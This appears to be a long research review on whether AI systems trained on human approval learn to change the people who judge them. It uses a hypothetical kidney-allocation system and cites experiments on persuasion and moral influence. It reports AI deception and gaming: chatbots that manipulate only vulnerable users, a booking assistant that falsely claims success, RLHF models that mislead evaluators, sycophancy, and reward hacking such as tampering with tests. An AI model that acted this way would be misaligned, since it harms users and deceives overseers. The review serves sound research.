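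The theorem shows that a longer horizon gives influence more time to make up for what the system gives up to exert it. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten years to shift how people value a year of life, a system trained on one-year episodes can't complete the shift and receive the resulting reward within an episode.

The remaining effect can work in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon takes some long-term harms into account. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses readers later, so it can score well over one step and badly over many. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they warn that a longer horizon might also lead a recommender to learn to make its users addicted.

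Together, these effects can make influence the better policy at some horizons and the worse one at others. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on down into negative numbers. Influence is better only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, which the paper calls contrived, influence is better at every odd horizon and worse at every even one. Developers therefore cannot count on a short horizon or a long one to rule out influence in every case.

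Developers may also be wrong about which horizon they have picked. Suppose a video service always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the entire session, even though the service appears short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time. Inaccurate predictions and changing audiences may weaken the effect in practice. Similarly, a kidney system that picks each explanation separately could end up with a ten-year horizon if developers kept retraining it to predict the panel's verdict.

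### Choosing better or changing the panel

The kidney system could raise its chance of approval by finding a better rule or by changing the panel. Let V be the reward for approval. Finding a better rule costs c, and the unshaped panel approves that rule with probability p. Changing the panel costs k, and the changed panel approves the existing rule with probability q. Changing the panel scores higher when

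qV − k > pV − c, which is the same as k < c + (q − p)V.

In the earlier illustration, an unshaped panel approved 80% of right rules, and a fully shaped one approved 90% of all rules. Suppose the better rule is certain to be right, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, and let V be 100. Changing the panel then scores higher if doing so subtracts less than c + 10 from the score. Even if finding the right rule subtracted nothing (c = 0), the system would score higher by changing the panel whenever that subtracted less than 10.

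Both c and k are likely to favour changing the panel. There is no agreed test for whether a moral rule is right, so c could be very high. The system already writes the explanations and runs the app, so slanting them may add almost nothing to k. Harm to patients and damage to public trust do not count towards k unless the training scores them. The health service could raise k by penalising slanted explanations, but it could penalise only those it detects.

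Changing the panel also becomes more worthwhile as the number of verdicts grows. If the same panel will judge n rules, the system incurs k once but c for every rule, so the condition becomes k < n[c + (q − p)V]. With c at 5, changing the panel is worthwhile if k is below 15 for one verdict or below 150 for ten. This assumes that the change lasts from one verdict to the next. If it faded, the system would have to change the panel again.

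Sometimes an AI system can earn a higher reward only by finding a better answer. When the proof checker Lean is the judge, for example, the system has no practical way to change how its answers are judged. A moral panel could come closer to this if its members were hard to sway and a good rule were easy to recognise.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the effect of each action on an evaluator's standards is known in advance. Current AI systems are often poor at following such changes even after they happen. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on months of generated conversations in which life events changed what the user wanted. All 25 picked the user's old preference more often than random mistakes would explain, and extra memory tools did not fix the problem. The researchers also tracked the preferences of 160 people around planned life events, but only for 13 weeks.

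This makes it less likely that an AI system could plan a ten-year change in public values. But training can reward influence that a system cannot predict, as in the earlier example of relatives rating its explanations. Carroll and colleagues add that even with perfect knowledge, developers would still face the central difficulty of deciding which of a person's changing standards should count.

It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for the kidney system. The health service could switch off the app, have human staff write the explanations, or keep the app but remove its estimate of healthy years. The public would probably develop differently in each case, so the same behaviour could count as influence when compared with one of these baselines but not with another.

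Researchers who study social media face the same problem. They have compared recommendation algorithms with feeds that show the newest posts first, with random recommendations and with having no platform. Carroll and colleagues admit that their baseline for the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, says the appropriate baseline depends on people's culture and stage of development.

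The DR-MDP has a single evaluator, whereas the panel represents a society. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could stand for a group's combined preferences, but these can change without anybody changing their mind. If older patients die before the panel meets, or the system screens out applicants who oppose the rule, the panel's average opinion moves towards the rule. People also argue with one another, which could spread the system's influence or help them resist it.

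The evaluator in these examples only reacts, but a real person can plan ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who knows that an algorithm adapts to her behaviour. If she looks far enough ahead, she can steer it towards the content she prefers in a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, she engages with the tempting content that the algorithm benefits from showing her. A health service might plan this way, for example by ignoring a slanted report to avoid encouraging more. Someone who opens the app to check her healthy years has little reason to think about a panel that will meet in ten years.

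### Why the scores cannot show that an influence is bad

Most people would probably say the system wrongs Bob. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. The tired Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. The energised Diana rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. She wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

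Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the two actions change her in the same way, so any objective that depends only on this structure must treat the two cases alike. Final reward favours both nudging Diana and converting Bob, while an objective that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want the system to treat them differently, although Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, because she may have a right to be left alone.

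One reply is that the mathematical description omits details that would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, such as whether the system deceived the person, whether she had asked for help beforehand and how easily she could refuse. Carroll and colleagues accept that more detail could separate such cases, but doubt that developers could capture everything relevant in a setting as varied as social media. Someone would also have to decide which details make an influence wrong and how much each matters.

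Once someone has made those decisions, the mathematics is straightforward. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP with a settled objective, good or bad, is equivalent to an ordinary decision process that keeps the full history in its state and gives all the reward at the end. They also find serious drawbacks in all eight objectives they compare, including several intended to prevent unwanted influence.

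The kidney panel's scores leave the same question open. Suppose the public gives the rule −100 today and would give it 100 after ten years of the system's explanations. Those scores could be the same whether the explanations corrected a mistake about the years of life saved or failed to mention the older patients who died waiting.

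## Do AI systems trained on human approval learn to work on the people who approve?

Even when the best-scoring policy would change the judges, training may never find that policy. In several experiments, systems trained on approval often learned to win it without doing what their evaluators wanted, mainly by exploiting weaknesses the evaluators already had, such as a poor view of the task or a preference for being agreed with. Most of these effects took place within one conversation or a few minutes of judging.

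### A robot hand and a news service

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, in which a person repeatedly chose between two short video clips of a system's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle, and the hand won their approval without learning the fine motor skills that grasping requires. The researchers training the hand dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

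The evaluators approved the hand's work because it appeared to grasp the object, but their values had not changed. They still wanted the object grasped, and would have changed their verdict if they had seen it from the side. If the members of a kidney panel had come to care less about waiting time, showing them more of the facts would not fix the problem, because their values would have changed.

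Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can change the people they serve. A news service that predicts what its users will click can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

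One experiment tested whether a learner would exploit this kind of shift when its training was supposed to ignore future rewards. An agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Because training counted only the immediate reward, the agent should always have defected, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost always did.

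The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Agents in large populations now often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but selection compared agents on results that their earlier choices had affected, so it favoured those whose choices had improved their later results. Selection was not the only cause, since Q-learning, a standard method, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without selection.

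This could happen with the kidney system too. Suppose many regions each run their own version, and developers train every version only on immediate feedback. If the health service then replaces the versions that regional panels reject with copies of the ones they approve, it will favour any version that has made its panel more likely to approve it, even though nobody trained it to do so.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service. Users became more interested in the topic of the top article, and types of user who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the service's predictions improved faster, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among services that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate services without it.

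Unlike the grasping task, this simulation involves a shift in preferences. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had written the rule that exposure changes their interests. The result shows that a training procedure can amplify such a shift, but not how easily real people's interests would move. One remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence. This worked in the simpler tests but did not work well in the news service.

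### Chatbots and simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on ratings from users simulated by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, an algorithm made responses like the highest-rated ones more likely and responses like the lowest-rated ones less likely.

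In the first experiments, every simulated user would reward some kind of bad response. Users in a therapy setting gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported their harmful wishes, and it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with its users, however extreme their views. Users marked down a booking assistant for mentioning that its booking tool had failed, so it learned to claim success or to discourage them from booking. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued.

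The fourth setting is closest to the theory of influence incentives, because the chatbot could affect the state of the person who would rate it later. In the simulation, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The chatbot's reward also came in the next part of a two-turn conversation, whereas the kidney panel meets after ten years.

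Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who would. Even when only 2% of users in the therapy setting could be influenced in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and to behave harmfully only with them. Their profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the profiles did not include these traits.

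Harm is hard to find when a model targets only vulnerable users. If 2% of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to see only two with a vulnerable user, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98^100). At the same 2% share, the trained model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the harm either.

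Paid evaluators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response and can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. The kidney system would have much more information about its judges if panel members had used its app for ten years.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix extra safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as 75% of the total in some runs. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, while the model's scores on the standard tests improved. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

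The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it considered harmful before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave the filter a written set of principles and one that trained the chatbot away from the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably. A health service that penalised slanted explanations of the kidney rule could have the same problem.

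The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence of the model's aims. Still, they suggest that an auditor could read a system's reasoning and find only concern for patients.

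Harmful behaviour also increased in models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over horizons of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse than training over one or two, but the longer training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about whether longer horizons encourage manipulation. The main limitation is that no real person took part. The experiments show what training can do if some people reward harmful responses, but they don't measure how many people would.

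### Real people with a few minutes to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running their own tests. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could count the evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

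For the reading task, the researchers used two rewards. One imitated human judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other was based on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a similar reward, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests like those the students tended to write.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
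|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task, evaluators chose between two possible answers. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

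Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. A few unusually gullible people could not account for the results, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The evaluators had not become lazy either, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

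Even if the evaluators had approved every right answer, their approval rate for right answers could have been at most about 2.4 times their rate for wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward, and 1.5 times after it. The ratio was also 1.5 to 1 for the partly shaped kidney panel, whose approval was weak evidence.

But nobody had shaped the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. Each person saw a question only once, and the model had learned what tends to convince people in a hurry. More time would probably have helped, since the reading task's answer key came from people who had no time limit. The kidney rule has no such key. Researchers could repeat the experiment with moral choices and measure how often people approved, but they would have to decide which choices were wrong before they could count the mistaken approvals.

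The errors were also hard to detect automatically. One method looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. The study used small models that are now old, and short time limits, but it is stronger evidence than the chatbot simulations because training on approval, or on a close imitation of it, made real people worse judges of the result.

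### What users reward outside the laboratory

A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

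OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. User approval had helped train the model, and the company then treated it as evidence that the training had gone well.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the next day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting could discourage flattery that people tire of, but could also reward a system for making its users easier to satisfy.

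The episode involved a real product with a very large audience, but it is weak evidence about causes because OpenAI had changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It was also easy to correct, because people noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI restored the old model in about 24 hours. If the update had changed what users valued, restoring the old model would not have reversed that change.

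Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether users reward conversations that could undermine their own judgment. They used AI classifiers to look for three kinds of "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The assistant might distort the user's view of reality, the user might hand over moral judgments to it, or the user might let it make decisions that depend on their values. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

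The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, for all three kinds of disempowerment. A preference model, an automated evaluator used in place of people during training, also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, although its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

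Ratings were lower than average when the conversation itself showed, through expressions of regret or other signs, that someone had acted or made a value judgment against their own values. But people regret a choice by the standards they still hold. If the kidney system had persuaded a patient to stop caring about waiting time, she would have nothing to regret, and this method would probably miss the change. The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgment in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that one could occur without leaving a sign.

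The study did not train a system on these ratings, so they show only what a system might learn from them. People who rate conversations may differ from those who do not, and some users may simply want to defer to an assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product, though the main finding is unflattering to the company.

### Changing values to win approval years later

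*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work on systems that score well without doing what their developers intended. Some systems exploit surface features such as length or flattery, while others reach an answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning. More capable ones may exploit an evaluator's blind spots or tamper with the tests. The survey also describes evaluators and systems adapting to each other during training, often in ways that entrench a shared blind spot. This sounds like the kidney system changing its panel, but these evaluators are typically reward models or AI judges, and they change because developers retrain them.

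The survey also cites evidence that systems trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later deceive people or game their oversight in other settings. If that extends to influencing people, a system might try to change its future judges without ever having been rewarded for it. None of the experiments described here tested this.

None of these studies shows a system changing people's values in order to win their approval years later. The news readers whose wants changed were simulated, and the service was rewarded for accurate predictions. The real evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers, but there is no sign that their wants changed.

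A study that could show this would need to follow real people for long enough to see whether their values changed, and to measure those values separately from their beliefs about the facts. It could randomly assign people to one of two assistants, identical except that one was trained on ratings given right after each conversation and the other on ratings given much later. A third group would use neither, to show how much people's values drift without them. If the second assistant's users changed most, and in ways that made them approve of its choices, training on later ratings would be a likely cause.

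Even then, the assistant might have persuaded people of something true. To test whether the reward determined the direction of the change, researchers could train two versions of the second assistant. One would be committed to giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life, and the other to giving them to those who had waited longest. If each version moved its users towards its own rule, at least one must have done so for some reason other than its rule being right.

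Time would be the main obstacle. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned harmful behaviour in a few rounds of training, each with new ratings. With ten years between verdicts, five rounds would take 50 years. Running the study in many regions at once would provide more verdicts per round but would not shorten the rounds. Researchers could wait months instead of years, or use simulated people, but they would have to argue that the results carry over. They would also need an ethical way to expose people to a system that might manipulate them. Williams and colleagues gave cost and ethics as reasons for not using real people even in their short experiments.

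A system could still influence later judges to approve of its choices without learning to plan for their verdict. The kidney system might do this if relatives' ratings taught it to leave out older patients. This could happen even if no panel's verdict affected the system's training, but only if conversations with an AI system can cause lasting changes in people's moral views.

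## Can conversations with AI change people's moral judgments, and do the changes last?

*Talk2AI* (2026) points out that many experiments on AI persuasion ask people for an opinion just before and just after a single conversation. Suppose a patient has one such conversation with the kidney system, and her approval of its rule rises from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale. She may have changed a factual belief, for example by learning that the rule saves more years of life than she had thought. She may have changed her moral standard, so that waiting time now matters less to her. Or she may have changed only her answer that day, because she had just heard one side or found it easier to go along with the advice.

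The questionnaire shows a two-point rise in each case, but the effect on a verdict in ten years could differ. An answer given on the day may be gone within a week, and someone could correct a false belief by showing her the records. A changed standard could last beyond that week and remain even after she sees the records.

Early experiments could not distinguish between these outcomes. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people random statements about their values, labelled as AI feedback, and asked them to choose between kidney patients. The statements had no detectable effect in one experiment and at most weak effects in two later ones. One statement had a stronger effect when the researchers attributed it to "expert psychologists" instead of AI.

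*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment that asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. About 70% said yes after ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, compared with 27% after it argued against. Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference.

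Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy but followed AI advice just as often. Advice with good reasons persuaded them no more than advice without reasons, although absurd reasons may have made them less likely to follow it. This looks like deference, in which a person adopts an answer to one dilemma but may apply her old standard to the next.

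### Five minutes on a moral lapse

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and followed them for two weeks. Each participant had eight five-minute conversations. Before each one, the participant read about a moral lapse, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, then rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved.

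In four of the conversations, a chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's immorality rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, a different chatbot made small talk on subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each lapse again straight afterwards, and 47 of them gave another rating about two weeks later.

The chatbot moved ratings in both directions. Among the 26 people who returned and had received both kinds of persuasion, the average rating of lapses they had first rated below 5 rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. For lapses first rated above 5, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 two weeks later. Average ratings hardly changed after the small talk.

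The paper reports the size of these effects as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For a change over time, d is often the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The paper gives d as 1.576 for strictness and 0.735 for leniency straight after the conversations, rising to 2.269 and 1.038 two weeks later. (The abstract has 2.069 for the highest figure.)

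A d above 2 would be extraordinary for five minutes of conversation, and these figures are probably not values of d at all. With 26 people, a d of 1.576 would make the average change about eight times its standard error. The p-value, which is the probability of so large a change if the chatbot had no effect, would then be far below the 0.001 that the paper reports. But if 1.576 is the standard deviation of the changes, the number to divide by, the p-value comes out at 0.001. The other three p-values fit this explanation as well. Dividing the average changes by the published figures gives more ordinary effects:

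| Direction of persuasion | Average change straight afterwards | Recalculated d | Average change after two weeks | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.25 points | 0.79 | 1.48 points | 0.65 |
| More lenient | 0.39 points | 0.54 | 0.53 points | 0.51 |

These are still medium to large effects, but they did not grow, because individual changes became more varied over the two weeks while the average change rose only slightly. The paper's own tests found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings, though a sample of 26 was too small to measure modest growth. On the same reading of the figures, the true average change towards strictness could plausibly have been from 0.6 to 1.9 points at first and from 0.6 to 2.4 points after two weeks.

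Another difficulty is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Someone who rates a lapse 9 today will often rate it a little lower next time, since an extreme answer is partly chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by examining the small-talk lapses that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, while ratings of the lapses that the chatbot had discussed stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so some of the later leniency would probably have appeared without the chatbot. The small talk was also unrelated to the lapses, and thinking about a lapse for five minutes might moderate a person's view even without a counterargument.

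The two-week follow-up makes it less likely that people changed their answers only for the day, though some may have remembered their last rating and repeated it. It doesn't show whether they changed their moral standards or only their beliefs about the case. The researchers told the chatbot to bring up motives, pressures and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who became more lenient towards the manager may have imagined that he was under pressure from his family, and may still disapprove of nepotism as much as before.

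The punishment ratings are inconclusive. They shifted slightly right after the conversations, but overall the shift had disappeared two weeks later. People whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness recommended more punishment, but only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot did not target punishment, and that people may decide on it separately.

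They also report that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, which they inferred because participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. But a person could notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

### Rules and consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure moral standards more directly. They made two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as a ban on killing (deontology), and one that argued for whatever has the best overall consequences (utilitarianism). They registered their plans for both experiments before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

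In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better outcome overall, so the two theories conflict. In the other half, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, and it is wrong under both theories.

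The researchers used these answers to give each person two scores. If A is the share of acts the person rejects where the theories agree, and C the share she rejects where they conflict, then

utilitarian score U = A − C, and deontological score D = C / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts where the theories agree and five of the ten where they conflict has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A high D means she tends to reject harm when she isn't judging by consequences. A perfect utilitarian has a U of 1, which makes D impossible to calculate, so the researchers left out the few people who answered that way.

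After the conversations, people who had used the rule-based chatbot had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had used the consequence-based one had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.73 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 77% of the other group.

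Every group in this experiment used a chatbot, but the researchers assigned people at random, so the difference between the groups shows that at least one chatbot changed people's answers. Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But at the end participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, and some may have recalled their earlier decisions.

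The second experiment gives better evidence of a changed standard, because people also answered questions they had not discussed. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone. Compared with people who worked alone, users of the rule-based chatbot had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77), and users of the consequence-based one had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation after death.

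To estimate the effect on policy views, the researchers combined how far a chatbot had moved people's moral scores with how strongly those scores were associated with support for each policy. By this estimate, the rise in deontological scores lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. Agreement with compulsory organ donation fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbots had not discussed any of the policies, so this result is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting a change in moral standards.

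Researchers can get an indirect estimate of this kind even when a group's overall support for a policy has not changed. The estimate also relies on a correlation between deontological scores and policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, but people with high deontological scores may oppose these policies for another reason, such as religion. People rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so nobody knows how long any effect on policy views lasted.

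The rise in utilitarian scores had no detectable effect on policy views. The researchers had predicted this, because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what the consequences will be. A panel judging the kidney rule after ten years would have the survival figures, so its members would disagree less about the consequences. A shift towards counting only consequences could therefore change their verdict.

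### How much is left after a month, or ten

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample and a longer follow-up. AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues, in conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare.

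Much of this advantage seems to come from the number of claims the AI systems made. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed them down and shortened their messages, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These results suggest that many people changed their beliefs about the facts, but the study measured only their overall support for each policy, so it cannot show whether their standards changed too.

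The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. In a separate experiment, an AI system had persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers had. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the best evidence available on whether such effects last for months.

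*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect on political attitudes remained after one month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that the effect on people's willingness to admit they might be wrong had not faded after 14 days, though two weeks may be too soon to see much fading.

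| Study | What the conversation changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Gap between the groups' deontological scores | 2 weeks | 58% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Gap between the groups' utilitarian scores | 2 weeks | 82% |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
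| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitudes | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | None detected |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a single curve. Changes in moral judgments might fade more slowly than changes in policy opinions, because people treat their moral judgments as part of who they are, or faster, because friends and family keep reinforcing people's old judgments. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, with no significant fading after two months. But those were beliefs about facts, and none of the studies in the table followed moral judgments for longer than two weeks.

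### From ten months to ten years

The longest of these follow-ups ended after ten months, so applying their results to a verdict ten years away is extrapolation. If each person had only one conversation with the kidney system, in the year it adopted its rule, the effect would probably be too small to matter by the time the panel met. But people would keep using the system until the verdict, so the panel's views would depend on how the effects of many conversations add up, some of them only days old.

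Suppose people discuss kidneys with the system once a month, and each conversation raises their approval of the rule by 1 point. If 40% of the effect survives each month, roughly as in the one-month study, the total never passes about 1.7 points. If 82% survives each month, which would leave 14% after ten months, the total levels off at about 5.6 points. If a small part of each effect never faded, the total would keep growing. These calculations also assume that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful when people have heard the arguments before.

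There is little evidence on repeated conversations. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true over four weeks, with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot improved their accuracy each time, by slightly more at the end than at the start, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks. If moral influence worked like this, a system could sway its users whenever they consulted it without changing their own standards much. Members of a kidney panel would then judge more independently if they could not ask the system for advice while deciding.

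Small shifts can matter when a whole population talks to the same system. Suppose approval of the kidney rule has a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, and 49% of the public is above the midpoint. A shift of 1.9 points, the size that Hackenburg and colleagues found months later, would raise this to about 52%. The chance that a majority of a random panel of 101 people approves the rule would then rise from about 42% to 66%. On a question that divides the public 80 to 20, the same shift would hardly ever change the result.

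Other influences would also affect people during those ten years. Participants in the two moral experiments heard from a single persuasive chatbot, and nobody argued the other side. Outside the laboratory, a patients' group could run its own system that defended waiting time, and the two systems' effects might partly cancel out. They would cancel out less if the rival systems leaned the same way to begin with. When Dickerson and colleagues asked several language models to choose between kidney patients, the models' answers were far more uniform than people's.

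Family and friends could also resist the system's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that an AI system's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A woman whose father has waited six years for a kidney will hear at home why waiting time should count, even if the app often leaves that argument out. Most families have nobody on the waiting list, though, so they would hear about the rule mainly from the system and the news.

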